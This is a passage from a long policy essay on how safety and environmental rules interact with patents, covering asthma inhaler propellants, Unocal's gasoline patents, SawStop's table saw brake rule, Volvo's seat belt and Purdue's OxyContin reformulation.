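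The history of Proventil HFA suggests that this second barrier was serious. The inhaler's last listed device patent expired in December 2016, but the FDA did not approve the Indian company Cipla's generic copy until April 2020. The FDA had approved the first generic HFA albuterol inhaler, Perrigo's copy of ProAir HFA, that February. This was more than 11 years after the ban took effect and later than the more pessimistic of the agency's two estimates. Even without device patents, patients would probably have waited several years for a cheap HFA inhaler.

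### What device patents add

*Tertiary Patents on Drugs Approved by the FDA* (Teng, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest count of device patents so far. Tertiary patents cover the delivery device, while primary patents cover the active ingredient and secondary patents cover the formulation or method of use. The paper identifies 331 products approved between 1986 and 2023 with at least one tertiary patent in the Orange Book. Of the 3,241 patent listings on these products, 1,751 were for devices and only 137 for active ingredients. Companies filed 28 per cent of the device patents after the FDA had approved the product.

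A device patent was the last to expire on 180 of the 331 products, and it extended protection by a median of 7.5 years beyond the other patents. The 56 inhaled products had a median of 7 device patents each and an expected 18 years of protection from the date of approval. Beall and colleagues had earlier found, in a smaller sample, a median of 4.7 extra years on products where a device patent expired last.

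William Feldman and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities on Inhalers for Asthma and COPD* (2022). The brand-name inhalers they studied, which the FDA approved between 1986 and 2020, had a median of 16 years of protection from generics. Only one of the 62 inhalers approved in that period contained a drug that worked in a new way.

Most of these figures give the scheduled length of protection, which sometimes ends early because a generic company defeats a patent or reaches a settlement. When Teng and colleagues allowed for early generics, median protection across all 331 products fell from 17.6 to 16.5 years. They also left out products without device patents, so their results can't show how common the practice is among all medicines.

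Beall and colleagues doubt that the HFA inhalers count as evergreening. They argue that if the term means extending protection without a proportionate benefit of any kind, the inhalers do not meet the definition, because the switch helped the ozone layer. If only benefits to patients count, many of the products in their study do meet it. The ozone argument applies to the valves and formulations that HFAs required, but not to features unrelated to the propellant, such as the "inhaler cap strap" that one of the patents covers.

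The FDA required a dose counter or indicator on new inhalers, so a generic company had to find a design that did not infringe anyone's patent. This safety requirement, which was unrelated to ozone, came on top of the CFC ban and made patents on counters more valuable.

### The challenge to Teva's listings

US law allows companies to list only patents that claim the drug or a method of using it. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, announced that it might treat improper listings as unfair competition. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FTC Revives Orange Book Listing Challenges*, the FTC sent warning letters to more than a dozen manufacturers in November 2023 and April 2024. IPWatchdog's *FTC Renews Campaign to Remove ‘Junk’ Inhaler and Device Patents* (2025) reports that the FTC had challenged about 400 listings by then. Some companies withdrew their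 patents. The Capitol Forum reported that many others preferred to wait and see how Teva fared in court.

Teva sued Amneal, which wanted to sell a copy of ProAir HFA, and Amneal asked the court to order five patents removed from the Orange Book. The patents covered parts of the dose counter and the canister, and none mentioned albuterol. According to FDA Law Blog's *What's in a Claim?* (2025), Teva argued that a patent claims a drug whenever the approved product would infringe it. ProAir contained the patented parts, so on this reading the patents belonged in the Orange Book.

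The trial court disagreed, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, sided with the trial court on 20 December 2024. It held that to be listed, a "patent must claim at least the active ingredient" (quoted by the law firm Cooley, 2025).

Teva asked for a delay while it sought a rehearing, arguing in its *Appellants Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Decision on Petition for Rehearing* (2024) that such patents had been in the Orange Book for decades and warning of a "mass delisting of hundreds of patents". Its concern about disruption was reasonable, since the FDA had published these listings for years without objecting. That may be a good reason not to punish companies for old listings, but it is a weak reason to let them keep the automatic stay. The judges paused their ruling in January 2025 and refused a further pause in March.

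Teva then asked the FDA to remove the patents in the ruling but left many similar ones in place. FTC's *Improper Orange Book Patent Listings for ProAir HFA, ProAir DigiHaler, ProAir RespiClick* (2025), a letter sent that May, identified 33 more listings on four Teva products. The four patents still listed for ProAir HFA were also listed for QVAR, a steroid inhaler with a different drug, which suggests that the patents had little to do with either drug. In December 2025 the FTC announced that Teva had asked to remove more than 200 listings covering over 30 products, and that other companies had withdrawn most of the listings it disputed. Teva agreed the same month to pay $35 million to settle an antitrust suit over inhalers, according to Borter's *Teva to Have ‘Improper Patent Listings’ Removed After Probe* (2025).

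Removing a patent from the Orange Book ends the automatic stay, but the owner keeps the patent and can still sue. Generic companies also lose advance notice of which patents they would have to fight.

The ruling also does not affect device patents that mention the active ingredient. Teng and colleagues' study found 180 products that gained extra years from a device patent. For 101 of them, the last patent to expire mentioned the ingredient and added a median of 9.6 years, compared with 4.3 years for the 79 where it did not. The court therefore removed the smaller part of the problem, and companies can presumably mention the ingredient in future patents.

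GSK's Flovent HFA had no generic equivalent until November 2026, when the FDA approved one in two strengths. Business Standard's *Cipla gets USFDA nod for first generic version of Flovent asthma drug* (2026) puts the US market for those strengths at about $350 million. Cipla will make the inhaler. Teva, which holds the application and has defended device patents on its own inhaler, will sell it. The approval came three months after the expiry date that Beall and colleagues had recorded for Flovent's last device patent. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that patents mattered more for Flovent than for Proventil.

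### Two replacements for HFA-134a

HFAs spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In a 2025 report to the other members of the Montreal Protocol, the European Union noted that people already knew this when HFAs replaced CFCs. According to the report, HFA-134a and HFA-227ea, the propellants in today's inhalers, have 1,430 and 3,220 times the warming effect of the same weight of carbon dioxide. For the two candidates to replace them, the figures are 124 for HFA-152a and slightly more than 1 for HFO-1234ze.

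Three large manufacturers have announced plans:

| Company | New propellant | Progress | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AstraZeneca | HFO-1234ze | UK approval of Trixeo, for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, in May 2025 | Whole range by 2030 |
| Chiesi | HFA-152a | UK approval of two strengths of Clenil, a steroid inhaler for asthma, in July 2026 | Whole UK range by the end of 2027 |
| GSK | HFA-152a | EU application for Ventolin | First launches in 2027, if approved |

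Each new gas depends on very few suppliers. Honeywell developed the medical-grade HFO-1234ze in Trixeo and sells it as Solstice Air, according to OINDPnews' *UK MHRA approves AstraZeneca’s reformulated Trixeo (Breztri) Aerosphere MDI with HFO-1234ze* (2025). Manufacturing Chemist's *MHRA approves Chiesi's low carbon inhalers for UK use* reports that Chiesi's HFA-152a comes from Orbia's plant in Runcorn, England. HFA-152a is already common in household aerosols, so a patent on the gas itself is unlikely to be an obstacle. But a generic company may still have to buy medical-grade gas from the same supplier as Chiesi, because the Runcorn plant, which opened in 2022, was the world's first to make HFA-152a for inhalers. A larger plant is under construction.

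Generic companies also face much the same tests. The EMA's guidance on changing propellants applies to any company, whether it is altering an existing inhaler or applying for a new one. Most of the testing costs are fixed, so they are hardest to bear for a small firm with one cheap inhaler.

### A quota instead of a ban

The EU has made the old inhalers' propellants scarcer rather than setting a date for removing the inhalers. Its quota system limits how much hydrofluorocarbon (the family of gases that includes HFAs) companies may put on the market, and since January 2025 it has covered inhalers, which used to be exempt. Each gas counts according to its warming effect, so a kilogram of HFA-152a uses less than a tenth as much quota as a kilogram of HFA-134a. The total quota falls to zero in 2050, which gives companies far more time than the US gave them to replace CFCs.

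In the United States, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 cuts the supply of these gases by 85 per cent by 2036. It guaranteed inhaler makers the allowances they needed for the first five years and sets no date for removing HFA inhalers either.

England's health service aims to halve the carbon footprint of inhalers by 2030, and Scotland's aims to cut its own by 70 per cent by 2028. These targets are performance standards, which specify only the result, so doctors can help to meet them by prescribing dry powder inhalers, which need no propellant. Non-pressurised inhalers already make up about half of those prescribed in Europe, and 87 per cent in Sweden, so the owners of the new gases face competition from a technology that has been available for decades.

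That competition has limits. Roche and colleagues point out that very young children can't use dry powder inhalers and that some other patients can't breathe in hard enough to use them. Pulse's *UK regulator approves first lower-carbon asthma inhaler* mentions a survey in which a third of patients reported worse asthma control after changing inhalers for any reason.

A quota is gentler than a ban because the cheap product can stay on sale as long as its maker can afford the gas. For example, when the UK approved the new Trixeo, The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA approves ‘world first’ low-carbon version of COPD inhaler* (2025) reported that the old version would stay available until the new one arrived. But companies can withdraw products without a ban. *MHRA approves first lower-carbon pressurised metered dose inhalers for asthma* (Bone, 2026) reported that Chiesi was due to discontinue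 two other strengths of Clenil and another inhaler, Atimos, from October 2026. If generic makers cannot afford the old gas or reformulation, a quota could still have much the same result as the American ban, only more slowly.

### What the new inhalers should cost

The British regulator that approved the new inhalers judges their quality, safety and effectiveness but does not control their price. The Pharmaceutical Journal cites an estimate that greener pressurised inhalers could save the UK 619,000 tonnes of carbon emissions a year. British patients get about 42 million pressurised inhalers a year, so the saving is about 15 kilograms per inhaler. If avoiding a tonne is worth £100, the climate benefit could justify a price increase of about £1.50 an inhaler. Even at £300 a tonne, the justified increase would be less than £5, whereas the first change of propellant added $26 to the price of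 an American inhaler.

The manufacturers have a reasonable case that they need some return. The propellant is part of the formulation, so changing it can alter how every drug in the canister behaves. Roche and colleagues, some of whom work for Chiesi, list the steps for HFA-152a, which include:

- animal studies of the gas, and then a trial in eight healthy men;
- a trial in people with asthma, to check that the gas did not narrow their airways;
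- the three dose-matching trials and, at the EMA's request, a three-month safety study;
- a new factory, because HFA-152a is flammable.

Chiesi announced in 2019 that it would invest €350 million in the project. If it sells 20 million of the new inhalers a year for ten years, it would recover that money by charging an extra €1.75 per inhaler, or perhaps twice that after allowing for interest and the risk of failure. The sales volume is a guess, but the calculation suggests that a fair return requires a much smaller price rise than the one Americans paid after 2008. According to the EU's report, this switch should also be simpler than the last one because the new gases resemble HFAs more closely than HFAs resembled CFCs.

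Public money can cover part of the development cost without raising the price of each inhaler. The British government and Kindeva, which makes inhalers for other companies, are jointly investing £33 million in low-carbon inhalers.

European buyers also have more bargaining power than American ones, and they paid far less for the first HFA inhalers. The US therefore has more to lose if HFA inhalers disappear before their replacements have generic competitors.

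A different law may come closest to a ban. Five European countries have proposed restricting PFAS, a large group of chemicals that persist in the environment, throughout the EU. The group includes HFO-1234ze and the HFAs in current inhalers, but not HFA-152a. Roche and colleagues cite the proposal as another reason to reformulate. Unless inhalers were exempt, the restriction would remove AstraZeneca's chosen propellant from the market and leave Chiesi's available. PFAS may well deserve restriction, and none of this shows that Chiesi influenced the proposal, but the company would gain from a rule that raised its rival's costs.

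## Patents on the required technology: gasoline, table saws and seat belts

After the CFC ban, Americans with asthma could at least choose between several companies' patented inhalers. A rule can also mean that every firm in a market needs a licence from the same company. This happened to California's oil refiners in the 1990s, and toolmakers feared it would happen with table saws. Carmakers avoided this with seat belts, supposedly because Volvo gave its patent away.

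### Unocal and California's gasoline

In 1988 the California legislature told the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to cut pollution from cars by the most cost-effective means, including rules on what gasoline could contain. For the stricter of its two sets of gasoline rules, CARB relied on the oil industry's research and did none of its own. Union Oil Company of California (Unocal) was one of the companies that offered results. Its scientists had measured how eight properties of gasoline affect exhaust, and they stressed the importance of T50, the temperature at which half of the fuel has evaporated.

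Unocal had also applied for a patent. The dates below come from the US Federal Trade Commission's 2003 complaint, *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California*. Unocal never admitted breaking the law, but most of the entries concern letters, meetings and filings that are easy to check.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 1990 | Unocal's scientists show their first results to senior management, which pays for more tests |
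| December 1990 | Unocal applies for a patent on low-emission gasoline |
| 11 June 1991 | CARB discusses draft limits, with none for T50 |
| 20 June 1991 | Unocal presents its results to CARB and argues for the importance of T50, without mentioning the application |
| 27 August 1991 | Unocal writes to CARB that its data are now "non-proprietary" |
| November 1991 | CARB adopts limits on eight properties, five of which appear in Unocal's pending claims |
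| February 1994 | The patent office grants the first of five patents |
| January 1995 | Unocal announces its patent rights and says it will collect royalties |

Mondaq's *In re Union Oil Co. of California* reports CARB's estimate that the standard required refiners to invest between $2 billion and $5 billion. They had spent much of this by January 1995, and the rule took effect the next year. In 1991 the refiners could still have asked CARB for a different standard, or bargained with Unocal while they had the option of opposing the rule. By 1995 they had rebuilt their refineries and had little choice but to pay Unocal or go to court. The FTC alleged that Unocal had reworded its pending patent claims to follow the standard as it took shape.

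Six large refiners fought the first patent in court, and a jury set a royalty of 5.75 cents per infringing gallon. Refiners that did not litigate could get a licence for 1.2 to 3.4 cents a gallon. Californians used about 14.8 billion gallons a year, and the standard applied for up to eight months of the year, so the jury's rate on all gasoline sold in those months would have come to about $570 million a year. At that rate, Unocal could have collected the equivalent of the refiners' whole investment in four to nine years. Unocal's own economist testified that drivers would pay 90 per cent of any royalty. Unocal sold its west coast refineries in 1997, after which other companies bore all the higher costs of making gasoline in California.

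The FTC filed its complaint in March 2003, and an administrative judge dismissed it that November. According to the FTC's summary, he ruled that much of Unocal's conduct fell under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects attempts to influence the government from antitrust law, and that the rest depended on patent questions outside the agency's jurisdiction. The commissioners overruled him in July 2004 and sent the case to trial.

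Unocal argued in a March 2005 filing with the FTC that CARB would have regulated T50 anyway and had no workable alternative that would have reduced infringement. The June draft had no T50 limit, which counts against the first claim, though CARB might have added one later without Unocal's help. If the second claim was true, disclosure might have left the standard unchanged. But disclosure would still have given CARB a reason to ask for a cheap licence before the vote, when Unocal had no royalties to lose and CARB could have postponed or relaxed the rule.

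Nobody ruled on these arguments, because the case settled after Chevron agreed to buy Unocal in April 2005 and needed the FTC's approval. Chevron was one of the six refiners that had lost to Unocal in court, and the FTC worried that Chevron could use the patents to coordinate with its competitors. Under the settlement that June, the two companies agreed to stop enforcing the patents, drop their lawsuits and give the remaining patent terms to the public. Drivers' lawsuits against Unocal ended in a $48 million settlement, according to Tycko & Zavareei's *CARB Compliant Gasoline Cases II*, a law firm's account. That is less than a tenth of one year's royalties at the jury's rate.

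The settlement gave the FTC everything it had asked for, but it came more than ten years after Unocal announced its patent, and a merger helped the FTC get it. Without the merger, the FTC would have had to defend in court a new interpretation of the law on lobbying.

### How SawStop's brake works

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it. SawStop's saws put a weak electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood hardly affects the signal, but a human body stores electric charge, so the signal changes as soon as skin touches the blade. The electronics then release a brake that jams into the blade and stops it, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table. All this takes less than five milliseconds, according to the National Consumers League's *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards*.

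The user usually gets a small cut. The user then has to replace the blade and the brake cartridge, which costs about $95. Wet wood and aluminium also conduct electricity, so the saw has a bypass mode for cutting them.

Stephen Gass, who invented the brake, first tried to license it to table saw manufacturers. *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, by a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), recounts that Gass won awards for the brake but got no licensing deals, and that he and his colleagues began making saws themselves in November 2004. They had already petitioned the CPSC in April 2003 to require such a system on every table saw. They were openly asking the government to create demand for a technology the industry had declined to license.

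The CPSC proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023. A saw would pass if it cut a test probe no deeper than 3.5 millimetres when the probe approached the blade at one metre per second. Underwriters Laboratories, a body that writes safety standards, had found that cuts deeper than 4 millimetres tend to need more than simple treatment. The CPSC subtracted half a millimetre because the probe lacks an outer layer of skin.

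### The CPSC's costs and benefits

CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that doctors and hospitals treat about 49,000 blade injuries from table saws each year, including about 4,500 amputations. The agency put the total cost at $3.97 billion a year, 69 per cent of it for pain and suffering, which it valued from jury awards. It then assumed that the brake would eliminate 90 per cent of the total cost and compared the benefit per saw with the cost of the rule.

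| | Bench saws (small and portable) | Contractor saws | Cabinet saws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of sales | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Benefit over the saw's life | $3,153 | $5,175 | $11,579 |
| Cost of the rule per saw | $338 to $1,210 | $531 to $1,376 | $576 to $1,276 |

The CPSC's cost estimate includes replacement parts and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw. It excludes royalties, which the agency treated as a transfer and could not estimate. The agency's main estimate was a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion for each year's output of saws, but it mistakenly calculated the benefits as if the brake prevented every injury. Using the agency's own assumption that the brake prevents 90 per cent of injuries, the net benefit is about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

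The benefit also depends on how one values pain. If only medical bills and lost work count, the benefit of a brake on an average bench saw falls to about $980, which is within the range of its cost. Most people who have lost a finger would count the pain too, but a buyer who rarely uses a saw could reasonably decide that the brake isn't worth the money.

The Power Tool Institute, whose members sell about 80 per cent of American table saws, argued that better blade guards, which an industry standard has required since 2010, were already solving the problem. The CPSC's study of injuries in 2017 found that saws without the new guards were about seven times as likely to injure someone. The agency conceded that if the guards worked that well, the rule might do slightly more harm than good.

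The trend in injuries makes this hard to believe. If the new guards cut the risk to a seventh, injuries should have fallen by more than 40 per cent once half the saws in use had them. Saws with the new guards did become the majority, but emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade injuries in both 2010 and 2021, while the number of saws in use grew by only 16 per cent. People who bought newer saws may have been more careful. A guard also helps only if it is on the saw, and in 22 of the 25 injuries that the study recorded on saws with the new guards, the guard was not in use.

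### Price and patents

Of the 437 comments on the 2017 proposal, only about 66 supported a mandatory standard. Many of the others were about price. The CPSC expected the price of the cheapest table saws to rise from less than $140 to $400 or more, and sales of all table saws to fall by 17 to 50 per cent. The agency admitted that the standard's benefit would be reduced because some people would keep an old saw for longer or cut wood with a more dangerous tool.

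Manufacturers also disagreed about the cost of redesigning their saws. The Power Tool Institute estimated $2 million to $10 million per company, while Gass said that SawStop had spent about $200,000 on tooling for its first large saw and $700,000 for its first bench saw. Even the lower figures would be a burden for a company that sells few saws. Seven of the 23 suppliers were small businesses, most of which would have had to buy a licence from a competitor or leave the market. In *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, complained that the CPSC had still not properly estimated the effect on them. The office had earlier suggested letting companies keep selling ordinary saws as long as they also sold one with a brake. The CPSC replied that this would leave many of the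 injuries unaddressed.

Unlike the inhaler makers, the incumbents in this market stood to lose from the rule. Bosch, Makita, Stanley Black & Decker and other multinationals sold most of the saws without brakes, and the rule would have helped a newer competitor, SawStop. This changed somewhat in 2017, when the German firm Tooltechnic Systems (TTS) bought SawStop and its patents.

The strongest objection concerned those patents. The CPSC pointed out that its rule was a performance standard and did not require SawStop's brake. But Bosch had already tried another method. Its REAXX saw used an explosive charge to drop the blade below the table without damaging it. In the CPSC's tests, the REAXX made cuts of 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 for SawStop's saw. SawStop took Bosch to the US International Trade Commission (USITC), where a judge found that the REAXX infringed two SawStop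 patents but not two others, according to the USITC. In January 2017 the USITC barred Bosch from importing the saw, so Bosch couldn't sell it even though its method would have met the CPSC's proposed standard.

By 2023 an Austrian company, Felder, offered another system, which detects a hand before it touches the blade and pulls the blade down with electromagnets. But Felder sold the system only on a saw that cost more than $25,000, while SawStop's cheapest model cost $900.

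The CPSC has no power to license patents or control prices. It proposed giving manufacturers 36 months to comply, instead of the usual maximum of 180 days, so that they could develop other systems or negotiate licences. Two of SawStop's patents had also expired since 2017. The extra time and the expired patents would have helped, but a delay gives a patent owner no reason to offer a licence, and Bosch's experience would have made other firms nervous about investing in their own systems.

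### SawStop's pledge

At a CPSC hearing in February 2024, some commissioners accused TTS of rent-seeking. According to Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public*, SawStop's chief executive, Matt Howard, answered that the company had a right to profit from its innovation. He had a point, because Gass had paid for the development when nobody else would. But a patent already lets an inventor profit from customers who want the invention, and the rule would have let the company profit from buyers who didn't want it too.

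On the day of the hearing, SawStop (2024) promised to give US Patent 9,724,840 to the public when a rule took effect. Howard said opponents had called this patent the key obstacle to safer saws. Two CPSC commissioners were unimpressed, noting in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and that Howard had declined to commit to licensing the rest on fair terms. He had told them, "We are not a gatekeeper." In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder over three of the other patents. The two companies settled within 78 days, according to Patsnap's *SawStop vs. Felder KG*.

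The pledge may still have had value despite the lawsuit, because the pledged patent may well have been the hardest one to design around. But a toolmaker could not have known whether its new saw would infringe any of the other hundred patents, and it would have needed to design and test that saw before the pledged patent became free to use.

Other companies said in 2024 that SawStop had refused to license its technology to them (Stuart 2024, *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*). Some of them were manufacturers that had turned Gass down in the early 2000s.

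### The withdrawal and its cost

The CPSC announced in August 2025 that it would drop the rule, along with others that "no longer align with agency priorities", as Woodworking Network reported in *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. The FTC's chairman, Ferguson (2025), supported the decision and wrote to the White House budget office that the "sole patent holder" had proposed the rule to eliminate competition. His claim, for which he cited an opinion column, was only partly right. SawStop's founders had asked for a rule, but the CPSC had named them as the petitioners in its notice, and Bosch and Felder had built working alternatives. The CPSC formally withdrew the rule on 29 September 2025. Any future rule would have to start with a new proposal (Federal Register, 2025), and none had appeared by late 2026.

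Fear of a monopoly was one of the main arguments against the rule, though not the only reason for its withdrawal, and without the rule more people will be injured. The CPSC's figures imply sales of about 651,000 table saws a year without a rule. At the injury rates it estimated, the saws sold in one year will, over their working lives, injure about 46,000 people badly enough to need medical treatment, and about 4,000 of them will lose a finger or part of one. Brakes would turn most of these injuries into small cuts. The rule would have prevented somewhat fewer, because some buyers will choose a SawStop anyway.

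The monopoly would probably have cost much less than the injuries. Even if TTS had charged its competitors $200 a saw on all 540,000 saws that the CPSC expected companies to sell under its lower cost estimate, the royalties would have totaled $108 million a year, about a tenth of the lowest estimate of the net benefit. The $200 is a guess, and a royalty would also have priced some people out of the market. TTS might have refused to license at all, which could have harmed buyers much more. That risk was a reason to demand a licence before adopting the rule rather than to give up on the brake.

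### How much Volvo gave away

In 1955, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven patented a seat belt in the United States that combined a lap strap with a shoulder strap. Volvo, which is often credited with inventing the three-point belt, introduced its own version in 1959 and received an American patent on it in 1962. Nils Bohlin, the Volvo engineer who designed it, joined the two straps at a low point beside the hip, which held the body better and let people fasten the belt with one hand. Volvo is commonly said to have let every other carmaker use the design for free.

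The claim that Volvo opened the patent is probably true in substance. Other carmakers adopted the design, and there is no well-known case of Volvo suing one of them over it. But the popular version comes largely from Volvo's own publicity, and Volvo had every reason to make the gesture sound as generous as possible. It is less clear whether Volvo formally gave up the patent, offered free licences to anyone who asked, or just chose not to enforce it. The difference would have mattered a great deal to a carmaker in the 1960s, because Volvo could have changed its mind if it had only chosen not to sue.

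The patent also gave Volvo less power over American carmakers than the story implies. From 1968 a federal standard required lap and shoulder belts for the outer front seats, but they did not have to be joined. Many American cars had a separate shoulder belt until the 1974 models. If Volvo had demanded a high royalty, carmakers could have avoided it by fitting separate belts. Drivers would have been worse off, because separate belts were a nuisance and people were less likely to wear both.

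Volvo could also afford to be generous with its patent because it made its money from cars, and a reputation for safety helped sell them. After Unocal sold its refineries, it could profit from its gasoline patents only by charging other companies to use them. SawStop was in between. It sold saws, but customers would have lost their main reason to choose them if competitors' saws had brakes too.

### Disclosure, licences and a second way to comply

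CARB could not have found Unocal's application by searching, because in 1991 the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted the patents. It now publishes most applications after 18 months, but a regulator can still finish a rule in that time. When a regulator is about to require a technique, such as a saw brake or a watermark for AI-generated images, a simple remedy is to make everyone who submits research or proposals list their patents and pending applications and promise in writing not to enforce any they leave out. Private standards bodies have long had similar rules. A written promise is also easier to enforce than antitrust law, which the first judge in the Unocal case thought did not apply.

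Disclosure alone would not have solved the problem with table saws, because SawStop's patents were already well known. The CPSC needed a licence that covered all the patents a competitor might infringe, stated a price, and applied while competitors were still designing their saws. SawStop's pledge covered one patent and was to take effect on the same day as the rule. Unocal's letter was weaker still, because it described the data as non-proprietary and did not mention patents.

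The best time to get such a licence is just before the final vote, when the patent owner has the most to gain from approval. The CPSC could not force TTS to license anything, but the law required it to limit harm to competition, so it could presumably have refused to finish the rule until TTS signed. Under the US Clean Air Act, by contrast, a court can order a patent owner to license on reasonable terms if companies need the patent to comply with certain federal pollution limits, no reasonable alternative exists, and the lack of a licence threatens competition. That provision did not cover California's own gasoline standard, and Congress gave the CPSC no equivalent.

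A second way to comply protects buyers even if the patent owner refuses to deal, as long as it works in practice. CARB and the CPSC could both call their rules flexible. CARB let refiners depart from its fixed recipe if a mathematical model predicted equally clean exhaust, but the FTC alleged that Unocal's patents undermined that flexibility too. Bosch's table saw used a different mechanism, and Bosch still lost its patent case. A regulator that relies on a performance standard to keep a market open should first check whether somebody can already sell a product that passes, at a price ordinary buyers would pay, without a licence from the company that asked for the rule. American carmakers could do that in 1968 by fitting two separate belts, but no toolmaker could do it in 2023.

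## Safety redesigns with side effects: OxyContin and child-resistant caps

SawStop's brake works whether or not the user is careful, but the effects of other safety redesigns depend more on how people respond. Asthma patients complained about HFA inhalers, yet most kept taking the same drug. When Purdue Pharma made its painkiller OxyContin hard to crush, many people who had been misusing it switched to other drugs, some of them deadlier. A milder worry about child-resistant caps was that parents would trust the cap and leave the aspirin within reach.

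### A crush-resistant pill and an expiring patent

OxyContin releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, so each tablet holds far more of the drug than an ordinary painkiller does. Anyone who crushed the original tablet could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping that version and replaced it, at the same price, with one that turned gummy when crushed. Annual sales of OxyContin had passed $3 billion by then.

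DiMario, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, traced Purdue's reasons for reformulating OxyContin through internal documents made public by lawsuits. In January 2004 a court ruled that Purdue could not enforce its OxyContin patents against Endo, which wanted to sell a generic. The consulting firm McKinsey then advised Purdue to cut most of its research but called an "abuse-resistant" OxyContin promising, with projected peak sales of about $2.9 billion a year. In 2005 a McKinsey consultant warned that new patents might protect the new tablet, but the old one would still go generic unless the FDA required "all Oxycodone formulations to have abuse-resistant characteristics". Purdue won its appeal in 2006, and Endo agreed to stop selling its generic. According to DiMario and colleagues, Purdue let the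 project slow down until 2009.

That last step is doubtful. Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, report that Purdue applied for approval of the new tablet less than six months after pleading guilty, in May 2007, to misleading the public about OxyContin's risks. If Purdue had shelved the project, it would hardly have been ready to file so soon. The archive is also incomplete, as DiMario and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the documents leave little doubt that Purdue saw the redesign as a defence against generics. Purdue did not introduce the safer tablet in Canada until 2012, when its patents there expired.

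### How a withdrawn drug shuts out generics

Purdue's change of tablet was a product hop, and the FDA made it far more effective by ruling out generic copies of the old version. FDA's *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013) explains that a generic company can refer to a drug in the Orange Book instead of repeating the original's clinical trials. The company must show, with some exceptions, that its copy has the same active ingredient, strength and form. If the maker has stopped selling the original, the FDA can approve a copy only after determining that the reason was unrelated to safety or effectiveness. Otherwise the FDA removes the drug from the Orange Book, and generic companies can no longer refer to it.

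On 16 April 2013, the FDA decided that Purdue had withdrawn original OxyContin for reasons of safety or effectiveness. An important OxyContin patent was due to expire that day, as Karst (2013) noted in *“Opioid Spring” Blossoms*. Purdue Pharma (2012) had argued for this outcome in a petition to the FDA, maintaining both that "the original formulation was safe" and that it had withdrawn that formulation for safety reasons.

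The FDA had decent evidence that the new tablet was harder to crush and dissolve, that it formed a gel in water, and that recreational users who snorted it liked it less than the old one. Studies of use outside the laboratory were weaker, and the FDA wrote that they "suggest, but do not confirm" less snorting and injecting. It reasoned that the two tablets relieved pain equally well and that the old one was easier to misuse, so the old one's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. Some patients lost a way to take the drug, because they or their carers had crushed the old tablets to sprinkle on food or give through a feeding tube. The FDA counted this as misuse too, since a crushed tablet could release a fatal dose.

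By this reasoning, a drug that was acceptable for 15 years can become unsafe because its maker has produced a better one. Any company with an ageing patent might be tempted to add a safety feature and withdraw the old product. But the FDA did not accept every such case. Endo replaced its own long-acting opioid, Opana ER, with a crush-resistant version in 2012. FDA's *Determination That OPANA ER (Oxymorphone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013), which followed two months after the OxyContin decision, found that Endo had not withdrawn the original for safety or effectiveness reasons, so generic copies could stay on the market. Users could still dissolve the new Opana in water and inject it. The agency apparently considered whether the redesign worked, which is some evidence against regulatory capture, even though Purdue's intentions were plain.

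Competitors could still enter the market by copying the new tablet, if they could get past its newer patents, or in some cases by using an approval route that RAPS's *Purdue's NDA for OxyContin Formally Withdrawn* describes as more expensive. The decision probably cost buyers a good deal. As a guess, if generics had taken half of a $3 billion market at half the price, buyers would have saved about $750 million a year, which gives an idea of how much the decision was worth to Purdue.

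### Heroin deaths after August 2010

Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, the heroin death rate more than tripled.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states to test whether the redesigned tablet pushed people toward heroin. In the years before the redesign, the share of people misusing OxyContin each year ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island, according to a large government survey. If the redesign led people to switch, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common, and they did. Before 2010, states with high and low misuse had similar levels and trends of heroin deaths. By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Misuse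 of painkillers in general did not predict the increase, so policies aimed at all opioids are an unlikely explanation.

Their best-known estimate is that the redesign caused as much as 80 per cent of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The national heroin death rate doubled in those years, and they calculate that it would have risen by only 21 per cent without the redesign, a difference of roughly 3,500 deaths in 2013 alone. They reached this estimate by extending their results to a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse, so it is much less certain than their comparison between real states.

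In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) fitted separate trends before and after each month from 2009 to 2011 to find the clearest break. For heroin deaths, it came in September 2010, the month after the switch to the reformulated pill. Shipments of oxycodone stopped rising in the third quarter of 2010, while none of the seven other opioids that the government tracked showed a significant downturn then.

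They also checked whether the rise could be explained by Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids to visitors from much of the eastern United States. Most of the crackdown took effect in the second half of 2011, too late to have started the rise. It may have added to the rise later, but they estimate that it explains at most a quarter of the increase in the states that had relied on those clinics.

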